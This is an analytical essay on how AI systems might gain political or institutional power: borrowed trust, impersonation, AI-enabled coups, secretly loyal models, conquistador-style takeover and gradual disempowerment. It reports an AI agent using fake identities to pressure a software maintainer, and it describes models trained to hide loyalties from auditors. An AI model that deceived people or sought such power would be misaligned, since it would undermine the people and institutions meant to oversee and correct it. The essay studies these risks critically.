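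Some letters aroused suspicion. One was supposedly from a single father named Rebecca, and a few legislators represented so few people that an unfamiliar name was enough to make them suspicious. Today's models would avoid mismatches like the first, but they couldn't easily get past a legislator who knows most constituents by name.

These letters borrowed the standing of a constituent, which doesn't depend on a personal relationship. A legislator answers people from her district because they can vote for her, so a stranger who plausibly seems to live there gets a reply. But a reply is a small favour, and the experiment didn't measure whether any legislator changed her mind.

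Legislators also lend their names to AI when they let it answer their mail. Kreps and Maurice Jakesch compared constituents' reactions to replies written by a person, replies written by AI with varying amounts of human help, and a standard form letter, which is a weak comparison but is what many constituents get. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* summarises the result as an increase in trust, because AI made the replies more personal and responsive.

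### Officials who take advice from AI

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He would ask what others had done, or whether he should think the opposite. His spokesman said he didn't share sensitive information with the chatbots. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, objected, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Voters had elected the parliament that chose Kristersson, and he was free to ignore whatever the chatbots told him.

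Albania's government seemed to go much further a month later, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, which noted that the government had given no details of human oversight. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. But MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* points out that the government was not handing procurement over to Diella alone. Rama said people would still make the final decisions, according to El País's *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026).

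More than a year later, Diella's role still looked mostly ceremonial. In October 2026 a human minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, promised that public procurement would start using AI that autumn, according to *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* by the Albanian broadcaster Abc News. The next month Diella presented a new system of centralised purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. There is no good evidence that Rama gave Diella the power to award contracts along with the title of minister.

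Other governments and parties have been more explicit about who holds authority. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. In Japan, the Path to Rebirth, a small party without a seat in parliament, said in September 2025 that an AI would become its leader, with a doctoral student as nominal leader.

An adviser can have a great deal of influence without any authority. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior discovers the best option for herself with probability E, and a subordinate discovers it with probability e. If she knows the answer, she makes her own choice. If only he knows, she does best to accept his recommendation, provided that their interests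 are close enough. He therefore has the real say with probability

(1 − E) × e

A minister who understands one tender in five, advised by an AI that understands 95 percent of them, would leave the real choice to the AI in 76 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.95), though she would sign every contract. If able civil servants helped her understand 70 percent of the tenders, the AI's share would fall to about 29 percent.

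The condition about shared interests matters as much as the probabilities. A minister who suspected that an AI favoured certain bidders would do better to ignore it, however well informed it was. El País reports that Albanian prosecutors put the head and deputy head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest, in an investigation into allegations that include the rigging of public tenders. Even if Diella has no relatives or friends to favour, as its earlier speech to parliament claimed, the people who build and run such a system do.

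### Legal persons, companies and signatures

Opposition politicians in Albania asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped commit fraud. In law, responsibility usually falls on a legal person, meaning anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Companies are legal persons, and New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River one in 2017, but no major legal system treats an AI as one.

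In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", mainly to settle who should pay for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission didn't adopt it. Among American states, Idaho ruled it out in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

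A company might still give an AI most of what legal personhood would. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that in some American states a person could set up a limited liability company, write into its founding agreement that it must act as a particular program directs, and then resign as its only member. The program would then control a company that could own a building and hire a lobbyist. Critics reply that under many state laws a company dissolves after a period without members, often 90 days, and that no court is known to have upheld such an arrangement.

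It would be simpler to use an ordinary company whose human directors follow an AI's advice. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be human, but it doesn't require directors to come up with their own ideas. At the AI's suggestion, they can sign contracts and hire the licensed lawyer that a company needs in court. Laws against AI personhood therefore do little to stop an AI from borrowing a company's standing, but they do ensure that a human can refuse to sign and that a court can punish her if she signs something unlawful.

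Public office works the same way. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot he called VIC make every decision. Only a registered voter could run, so the ballot carried Miller's own name, and about 3 percent of voters chose him. If he had won, nothing would have obliged him to obey VIC.

### Borrowing without consent

An impostor exploits another person's reputation without permission. In the summer of 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable that became public in July. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and weren't very sophisticated.

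Better imitations would succeed more often, at least for a while. Foreign ministers answer messages from an American secretary of state because of his office, so an impostor needs no history with them. But the deception works only until somebody checks with the real Rubio, and the more unusual the request, the sooner they are likely to check.

An invented person is harder to check than an impersonated one, because there is no original to ask, but starts without a reputation. The attack on XZ Utils, a free data compression tool included in many Linux systems, shows how an attacker can build one. For years one volunteer did most of the maintenance. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, probably also fake, complained about the project's slow pace and pressed him to share control. He did, and in early 2024 Jia Tan added hidden code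 that could have let an attacker into a huge number of machines.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the code that March while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than they should. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and there is no evidence that AI was involved. The case supports the claim that trust takes time to earn, since even a skilled and dishonest newcomer had to do real work for more than two years to gain enough of the maintainer's trust to exploit it. It also shows that a patient attacker may be willing to wait that long. A person can maintain only a few such identities, whereas an AI could maintain hundreds at once.

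In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project, who refused. The case shows that agents have begun to try something like what the accounts around Jia Tan did, and that a person who controls access can still refuse. It doesn't show how often such pressure would work.

### Refusal, exposure and suspicion

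A single refusal matters little if there are many other people to ask. If each lobbyist in a state capital has a 10 percent chance of agreeing to work with an AI, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one in twenty agrees is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

Refusal matters much more when only one person has what the AI needs. A software project may have a single maintainer, and the dairy exemption needs the consent of a particular committee chair. Borrowed trust can get a proposal in front of the chair, but she can still refuse it.

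A lobbyist who agrees to help may not do what he says. To keep his fee, he may tell the AI's owner that the chair is starting to agree when she has said no. Human clients have the same problem, though they can ask to attend the meeting. An AI could compare his account with those of other lobbyists, or with how the chair later votes, but by then it may be too late. He can also quit or ask for more money when the plan can't go ahead without him.

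If the chief of staff knows that the veteran uses an AI for his farm counts, she has nothing to discover. If he has hidden it, she may wonder what else he has hidden, and he could lose the relationship even if every figure was right. False identities are more fragile still, especially in large numbers. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of exposure in a year, and exposing one leads investigators to all the others. A single identity would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting two years. For a network of a hundred, the chance that none is exposed in that time would be

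0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 28,000. A careful deceiver would try to keep the identities unconnected, but if they all work towards the same end, their common purpose may connect them.

Fakes also make people warier of everyone else. A single college student generated about 7 million of the 21.7 million comments that the Federal Communications Commission received on its internet rules in 2017. Only 6 percent of the comments were unique, which made the fraud easy to detect, but language models can make every comment different. If a legislator gets 100 genuine letters about a bill and 900 convincing fakes, each letter has only a 1 in 10 chance of being real, and she has good reason to stop counting them. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to rely more on polls and town meetings.

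This hurts honest strangers most, including an honest AI with only a good memo to offer. It should help the veteran, whom the chief of staff has met many times and can call back on a number she knows. As fakes get better, his word becomes more valuable to her, so he can charge more for lending it to an AI.

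## Gaining power without a long record

The veteran lobbyist took fifteen years to become someone whose figures a chief of staff accepts without checking. Volodymyr Zelensky, a comedian who had never held public office, won the presidency of Ukraine in 2019, less than four months after announcing his candidacy. Cases like his would refute the claim that political assets take years to build only if the newcomers didn't already have such assets when they started.

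### Why a crisis helps strangers

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber gave three reasons why people obey their rulers. Under traditional authority, they obey out of custom, as villagers obey a chief whose grandfather was chief. Under legal authority, they obey whoever holds an office according to the rules. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person, such as a prophet or a warlord, because they believe that person has extraordinary gifts.

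Custom takes generations to form, so traditional authority is of little use to a new kind of actor. Someone can gain legal authority in a minute, but only if other people give them an office. Soldiers who could ignore a president-elect in the morning must obey her once she takes the oath at noon. Charismatic authority requires neither custom nor office, and Weber thought it arose mainly in times of distress, when ordinary officials and routines had stopped working.

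A little arithmetic shows why distress helps a stranger. Suppose a town can hand its affairs to an unknown leader. Success would be worth 100 to the town, failure would cost it 100, and keeping the present leaders would change nothing. The town should take the risk only if the stranger has at least a 50 percent chance of success. Now suppose that a flood is coming, and that under the present leaders the town is sure to lose 60. If p is the stranger's chance of success, she is worth trying when

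100p − 100(1 − p) ≥ −60, so p ≥ 0.2

The townspeople have learned nothing new about her. They accept weaker evidence because their alternative has become worse.

Weber also thought charismatic authority was unstable. A leader has to keep proving her gifts, and her followers drift away if she keeps failing. Her movement lasts only if it turns into an organisation with rules and offices.

The rise in Ukrainians' trust in Zelensky during the war fits this account. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, fewer than four in ten told pollsters that they trusted him. By May about nine in ten did. His record from nearly three years as president hadn't impressed them, but he showed courage by staying in Kyiv while Russian troops approached. An AI that ran a city's evacuation well might also win trust within days, but it couldn't show courage in the same way, because a program with copies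 elsewhere doesn't risk its life by staying.

### Amateurs in Congress

Newcomers have also been doing better in ordinary elections. *Evaluating (in)experience in congressional elections* (Porter and Treul, 2024) summarises data on every candidate on the ballot for the US House of Representatives between 1980 and 2020. From the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, three-quarters of newly elected members had already held an elected office, such as mayor or state legislator. From 2016 to 2020, only half had. The USC Price School describes an unpublished study that found a similar drop in the Senate, where the share of winners who had held elected office before fell from about 85 percent in the 2000s to under 55 percent across 2020 and 2022.

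Experienced House candidates have mostly been losing in primaries, in safe seats where no incumbent is running. The amateur who beats them then wins an easy general election. She has to win over primary voters herself, but in November many people vote for her because of her party's name, which is another case of borrowed trust.

An experienced candidate used to start with a network of donors, a campaign organisation and a reputation for public service. Porter and Treul find that amateurs now make up most of the top fundraisers. According to *No Experience Required*, a study of money in House primaries, nearly half of experienced candidates in races without an incumbent in 2018 lost to someone who had never held office. From 2016 to 2020, amateurs were more likely to win their primaries if they had raised more early money from outside their districts. In earlier elections, early money from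 inside the district was the best predictor of later fundraising.

That change matters for the claim about time, because a candidate needs years to get to know the rich people in one district but can reach small donors across the country with a good video. An AI could help her write to all of them. Some of the link between donations and winning may exist, though, because donors like to back candidates who already look likely to win.

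Experience can even count against a candidate. Porter and Treul find that Republicans do better if they have no political background of any kind. FiftyPlusOne's *House members keep losing their bids for higher office* reports that, from 1990 through 2024, about 30 percent of House members who gave up their seats to run for another office (83 of 279) failed to win their party's nomination. The failure rate in 2026 is higher than in any of those cycles, including 2020, when it was 50 percent. These members had long records, but many voters saw them as part of an institution those voters disliked.

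The share of winners who are amateurs is a poor measure of an individual amateur's chances, because so many amateurs run. Suppose 80 of every 100 candidates for open seats are amateurs, and amateurs win half the seats. An experienced candidate is then four times as likely to win as an amateur.

Amateurs' lack of experience seems to hold them back once they are in office. *Amateur hour in Congress* (Porter, 2025) describes an analysis of more than 2.2 million actions by House members between 1980 and 2022, such as writing bills and supporting other members' bills. In their first term, amateurs were about 10 to 20 percentage points less likely than experienced officeholders to work with the other party. First-term members who had served in state or local office cooperated about as often as long-serving ones, so the gap doesn't come simply from being new to Congress. The gap had largely disappeared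 by the amateurs' third term, about six years after they arrived.

The six-year figure may not measure learning alone. Voters may have removed some of the most combative amateurs before a third term, and some amateurs had promised not to compromise, so they may have refused to cooperate on purpose. Studies of other legislatures also suggest that only some kinds of experience help. Hansen and Treul (2024), in *Prior Experience and State Legislative Effectiveness*, compared lawmakers in all 50 state legislatures and found that, among occupational groups, only lawyers seemed to be more effective than their colleagues. Loyola University Chicago's *Does political experience make lawmakers effective* reports that former members of a state's lower house did better on reaching its senate, but former mayors and school board members did no better than complete newcomers.

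An AI cannot be one of these amateurs, because the Constitution requires House members to have been citizens for seven years. But it could write speeches and plan strategy for a candidate with an appealing life story and no record.

### What Macron had before he started

Emmanuel Macron had never won an election when he launched a political movement, En Marche, in April 2016. Thirteen months later he was president of France, and in June 2017 his party won 308 of the 577 seats in the National Assembly.

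By the time Emmanuel Macron founded En Marche, however, he had been economy minister for more than a year and a half, so voters knew his face and television stations wanted interviews. Before that he had been deputy secretary-general at the presidential palace, where he dealt with ministers and business leaders every day. He had graduated from the École nationale d'administration, the college that trained much of France's governing class, and belonged to the elite corps of finance inspectors. In nearly four years at the Rothschild bank, he had earned a good deal of money and met wealthier people. His campaign later spent about €16.7 million, much of it borrowed from a bank.

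Macron built a party in thirteen months, but he used contacts he had been making since he graduated in 2004, thirteen years before he won the presidency. He skipped the long service in town halls and parliament that French presidents usually had behind them. His case suggests that politicians can build trust in more than one way, but it is much weaker evidence that they can build it quickly.

Macron was also lucky. President François Hollande decided not to run again. François Fillon, the conservative favourite, lost support after a newspaper reported in January 2017 that he had paid his wife from public funds for work she may not have done. In February François Bayrou, a centrist who had run for president three times, withdrew to support Macron. Macron won 24 percent of the vote in the first round and Fillon 20 percent, and Bayrou's voters alone may have accounted for the difference.

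Many of the new En Marche deputies had no political background. About half of the party's candidates had never held elected office, and some had applied online. The deputies won because voters had just elected Macron president and wanted him to have a majority. Porter counts En Marche among the outsider movements that brought disruption but not necessarily effective government.

Zelensky had never held political office before he became president, but he had been famous for years. From 2015 he played a schoolteacher who unexpectedly becomes president in *Servant of the People*, a popular television series on a channel owned by the billionaire Ihor Kolomoisky. Voters felt they knew him, although some of their impression came from the fictional character. An AI product with hundreds of millions of users would also be famous, but it would have no candidate of its own to run for office.

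### Conquerors who arrived with few men

Some people have gained far more power than Macron after starting with much less. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to argue that a small group, or a small AI, could take over a large part of the world.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and by 1521 he had taken its capital. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized the emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

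Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, describes conquest as a diplomatic process in his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. The conqueror persuades some people to obey him, wins a battle with their help, and gains more allies for the next one. In Kokotajlo's version with AI, one group of humans with AI advisers defeats the others, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers. He has argued against the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over.

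Local allies explain much of what looks miraculous about Cortés's conquest. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he commanded about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Historians such as Matthew Restall therefore describe the conquest as partly a war among the peoples of Mexico. The city-state of Tlaxcala had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. It fought Cortés too when he arrived, but joined him within weeks. The Tlaxcalans had no long record to judge him by, but they had seen how well his men fought and knew that he wanted to defeat their enemy. They had less reason to rely on his promises about what would follow the war, and Kokotajlo notes that the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies.

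A shared enemy can bring strangers together quickly, which is evidence against the strict version of the claim that nothing can substitute for a long record. A legislator might similarly accept help from an AI she distrusts if it could defeat a bill that would ruin her.

Readers also objected that disease, more than skill, had defeated the Aztecs and Incas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor among many others, and a plague and a civil war had already weakened the Incas. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that small groups can conquer quickly "in times of chaos & disruption, at least," then withdrew it after reading three history books. His better reply is that disease played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso's warships were superior to any others in the Indian Ocean, and he took ports rather than whole empires. None of the three cases shows that cunning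 would have been enough without some other large advantage.

Luck is harder to assess. Kokotajlo argues that three such conquests by people from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence. When asked about failures after his talk, he said that perhaps six to twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas and died out, from starvation or other causes, and that Cortés and Pizarro nearly had too. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, later led an expedition to Florida and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

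Kokotajlo's explanation of the conquests partly supports the sceptics. He thinks the invaders were better at diplomacy because they had experience of first encounters with unfamiliar peoples and the locals didn't. Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for a century. Kokotajlo also accepts that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their audiences by claiming to speak for a great king, and so by relying on his standing rather than their own. For AI, he suggests that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits as an experience advantage." The sceptics deny this, and the conquests can't settle the question because the conquerors weren't noticeably more intelligent than the people they defeated.

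### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

All these newcomers still needed other people, but an AI might gain power by making people's cooperation unnecessary. If machines under one person's control replaced the chair of a committee, her chief of staff and the officials who carry out the law, nobody would have to win their trust.

Rulers have long depended on people who could refuse their orders. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, soldiers entered the parliament, but the members inside voted against martial law, and it ended within about six hours. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out and that he hadn't carried out the order.

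The interview in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) starts with how people stage coups without AI. A few plotters can't fight an army. The political scientist Naunihal Singh has argued that they succeed by convincing other soldiers that the coup has already won, since few officers want to be on the losing side. The plotters therefore need some active helpers and a great many people who stand aside.

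Every helper is also a risk. If a plot needs 50 officers, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8 percent

With five officers and machines in place of the other 45, it is 77 percent.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. The first is for a head of state to replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are openly loyal to him and follow even his illegal orders. Many people would notice, but he could present each replacement as a way to save money or keep up with a rival army.

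The second is secret loyalty. An executive at an AI company could train its models to serve him while they appeared to serve their users. If those models helped build later ones, they could pass the loyalty on. An army might then test the models, find nothing wrong and put them in charge of its drones. This would resemble the attack on XZ Utils, except that a single deception could put disloyal models in thousands of positions.

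The third is exclusive access. For some months, a few people at the leading company might be the only ones able to use a system that plans, hacks and designs weapons better than any human. They could do the work of a large staff without hiring one, and outsiders might not know how far ahead they were.

These routes are possibilities rather than forecasts, and nobody has taken any of them. They call for different precautions. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, outside auditors to check them for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the most capable models. An executive who hid secret instructions in one company's systems would find it harder to take control of an army that bought from several companies.

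A comment on the report points out that a would-be dictator who used AI to seize power would himself have to trust it to hand that power to him, and he couldn't easily use humans to control it. If its real goals differed from his, he would already have removed the people who might have stopped it. A cautious plotter might therefore prefer colonels he can bribe to an AI he doesn't understand, but many plotters in history weren't cautious.

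### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose control without anyone trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that small improvements in AI could be enough to cause this, even if no AI is hostile.

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because of votes and laws, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people bargaining power even where their formal rights are weak, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight.

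AI then becomes cheaper and better than people at one job after another. Employers that switch to it save money, and ministries that switch work faster. Workers earn a smaller share of income and pay a smaller share of taxes, so a government loses less by ignoring them. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil revenue answer less to their citizens for a similar reason, though they dispute how large the effect is.

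Losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in another. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can pay for lobbying against limits on it. People who get their news and much of their conversation from AI systems may find it harder to organise against those systems. Ministers who began by asking a chatbot for a second opinion may no longer have staff who can advise them. Eventually, people might keep their votes and titles but have little effect on what happens and no way to regain their influence.

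*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns a scenario of this kind into a flowchart. In it, capable AI comes into wide use, people lose the jobs that supported them, and they can no longer afford basic needs. Because no single machine or decision causes the harm, much of the remedy has to come later, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

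People who lose their work may not lose their influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet few groups defend their benefits more successfully, because they vote. If citizens kept their votes and owned shares in automated companies, they might do equally well. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need everyone else's labour, and that younger workers support pensions because they expect to draw one. No government has yet been able to manage with almost nobody's labour, so it is unknown what would happen to voting rights if one could.

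A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that gradual scenarios assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That is a lot to assume about a slow process, since people who lose influence over twenty years have many chances to object while they still have some. Voters who saw unemployment double could tax AI or keep it out of certain jobs. Whether they would do so in time depends partly on how much they would lose by holding back when other countries didn't.

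### Who appoints the machines

Both arguments assume that somebody has already given the AI its posts. A sceptic can answer that the appointment is the hard part. Before an AI can work as a tax inspector or command an air defence battery, a minister has to sign the contract, a legislature has to pay for it, and officers whose careers depend on the old arrangement have to allow it. Each of them will want to know whether the AI is reliable. For the most dangerous posts, the evidence builds up slowly, because wars don't provide the thousands of comparable cases needed to rule out rare failures, and an AI that recognised a simulation might behave better in it.

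This answer brings back the trust claim in a weaker form. A king has to keep his guards loyal every day, and any of them can change their mind on the night of the coup, whereas a minister who approves an AI system has to trust it only once. Because the same model can fill many posts, one approval may cover 10,000 of them. The minister need not intend to hand over that many. She may approve a trial for parking fines, then one for benefit claims, then one for audits, each time because the previous trial went well.

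Withdrawing approval can also become harder than giving it. If the clerks who used to handle benefit claims have retired and nobody has trained new ones, a minister who discovers a fault in the AI system can't switch it off without stopping people's payments. She may keep it running for years after she has stopped trusting it. The sceptic's answer works best if institutions keep enough people to do the job without it.

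### When rivals force the choice

The minister might approve a system she distrusts if she fears what a rival will do with one. Suppose two hostile countries are each deciding whether to automate their air defences. A country that automates alone gains an advantage worth 20, and its rival loses 30. If both automate, the advantages cancel out. Each government thinks its own system has a 15 percent chance of a failure that would mean a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 15.

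| | Rival keeps humans | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans | 0 | −30 |
| Automate | 20 − 15 = 5 | −15 |

A government does better by automating, whether or not its rival does. So both automate, even though neither trusts its system much, and each ends up with a payoff of −15. Both would have preferred that they both keep humans in charge.

Enough distrust can still keep governments from automating. If the chance of failure is above 20 percent, a government no longer gains by automating alone, so both governments can keep their human crews as long as each expects the other to do the same. Above 30 percent, a government would keep its crews even if its rival automated. Competition therefore lowers the standard of reliability an AI has to meet but doesn't remove it.

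*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models AI companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work, but leaves less for preventing a disaster. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. If the market is large enough, the firms race even though building such a system has a negative expected value. Racing can still make sense to each firm, partly because staying out wouldn't protect it from a disaster that a competitor caused.

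Competitive pressure is much weaker in legislatures and courts than in firms and armies. Companies can go bankrupt, which is why Patel expects automated firms to outcompete the rest, and armies can lose wars. But a state court has no competitor that could take over its cases, and the chair of the agriculture committee won't lose her position to a faster rival. She could lose her seat to a challenger with a better AI, but that gives her a reason to use AI in her campaign, not to let it decide what goes into a bill. Competition is therefore likely to bring AI into firms, campaigns and armies well before it gives AI a formal say in legislatures and courts, though an AI that controlled enough firms or weapons might not need a formal say to have power over them.

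Rivals can also agree to limit how much control they give AI. The two governments in the example would both gain from a treaty that kept humans in charge of air defences, if each could check that the other was complying. Inspectors can count missiles and visit command posts, but they would find it harder to tell whether the officer at the console makes the decision or only presses the button when the software prompts her.
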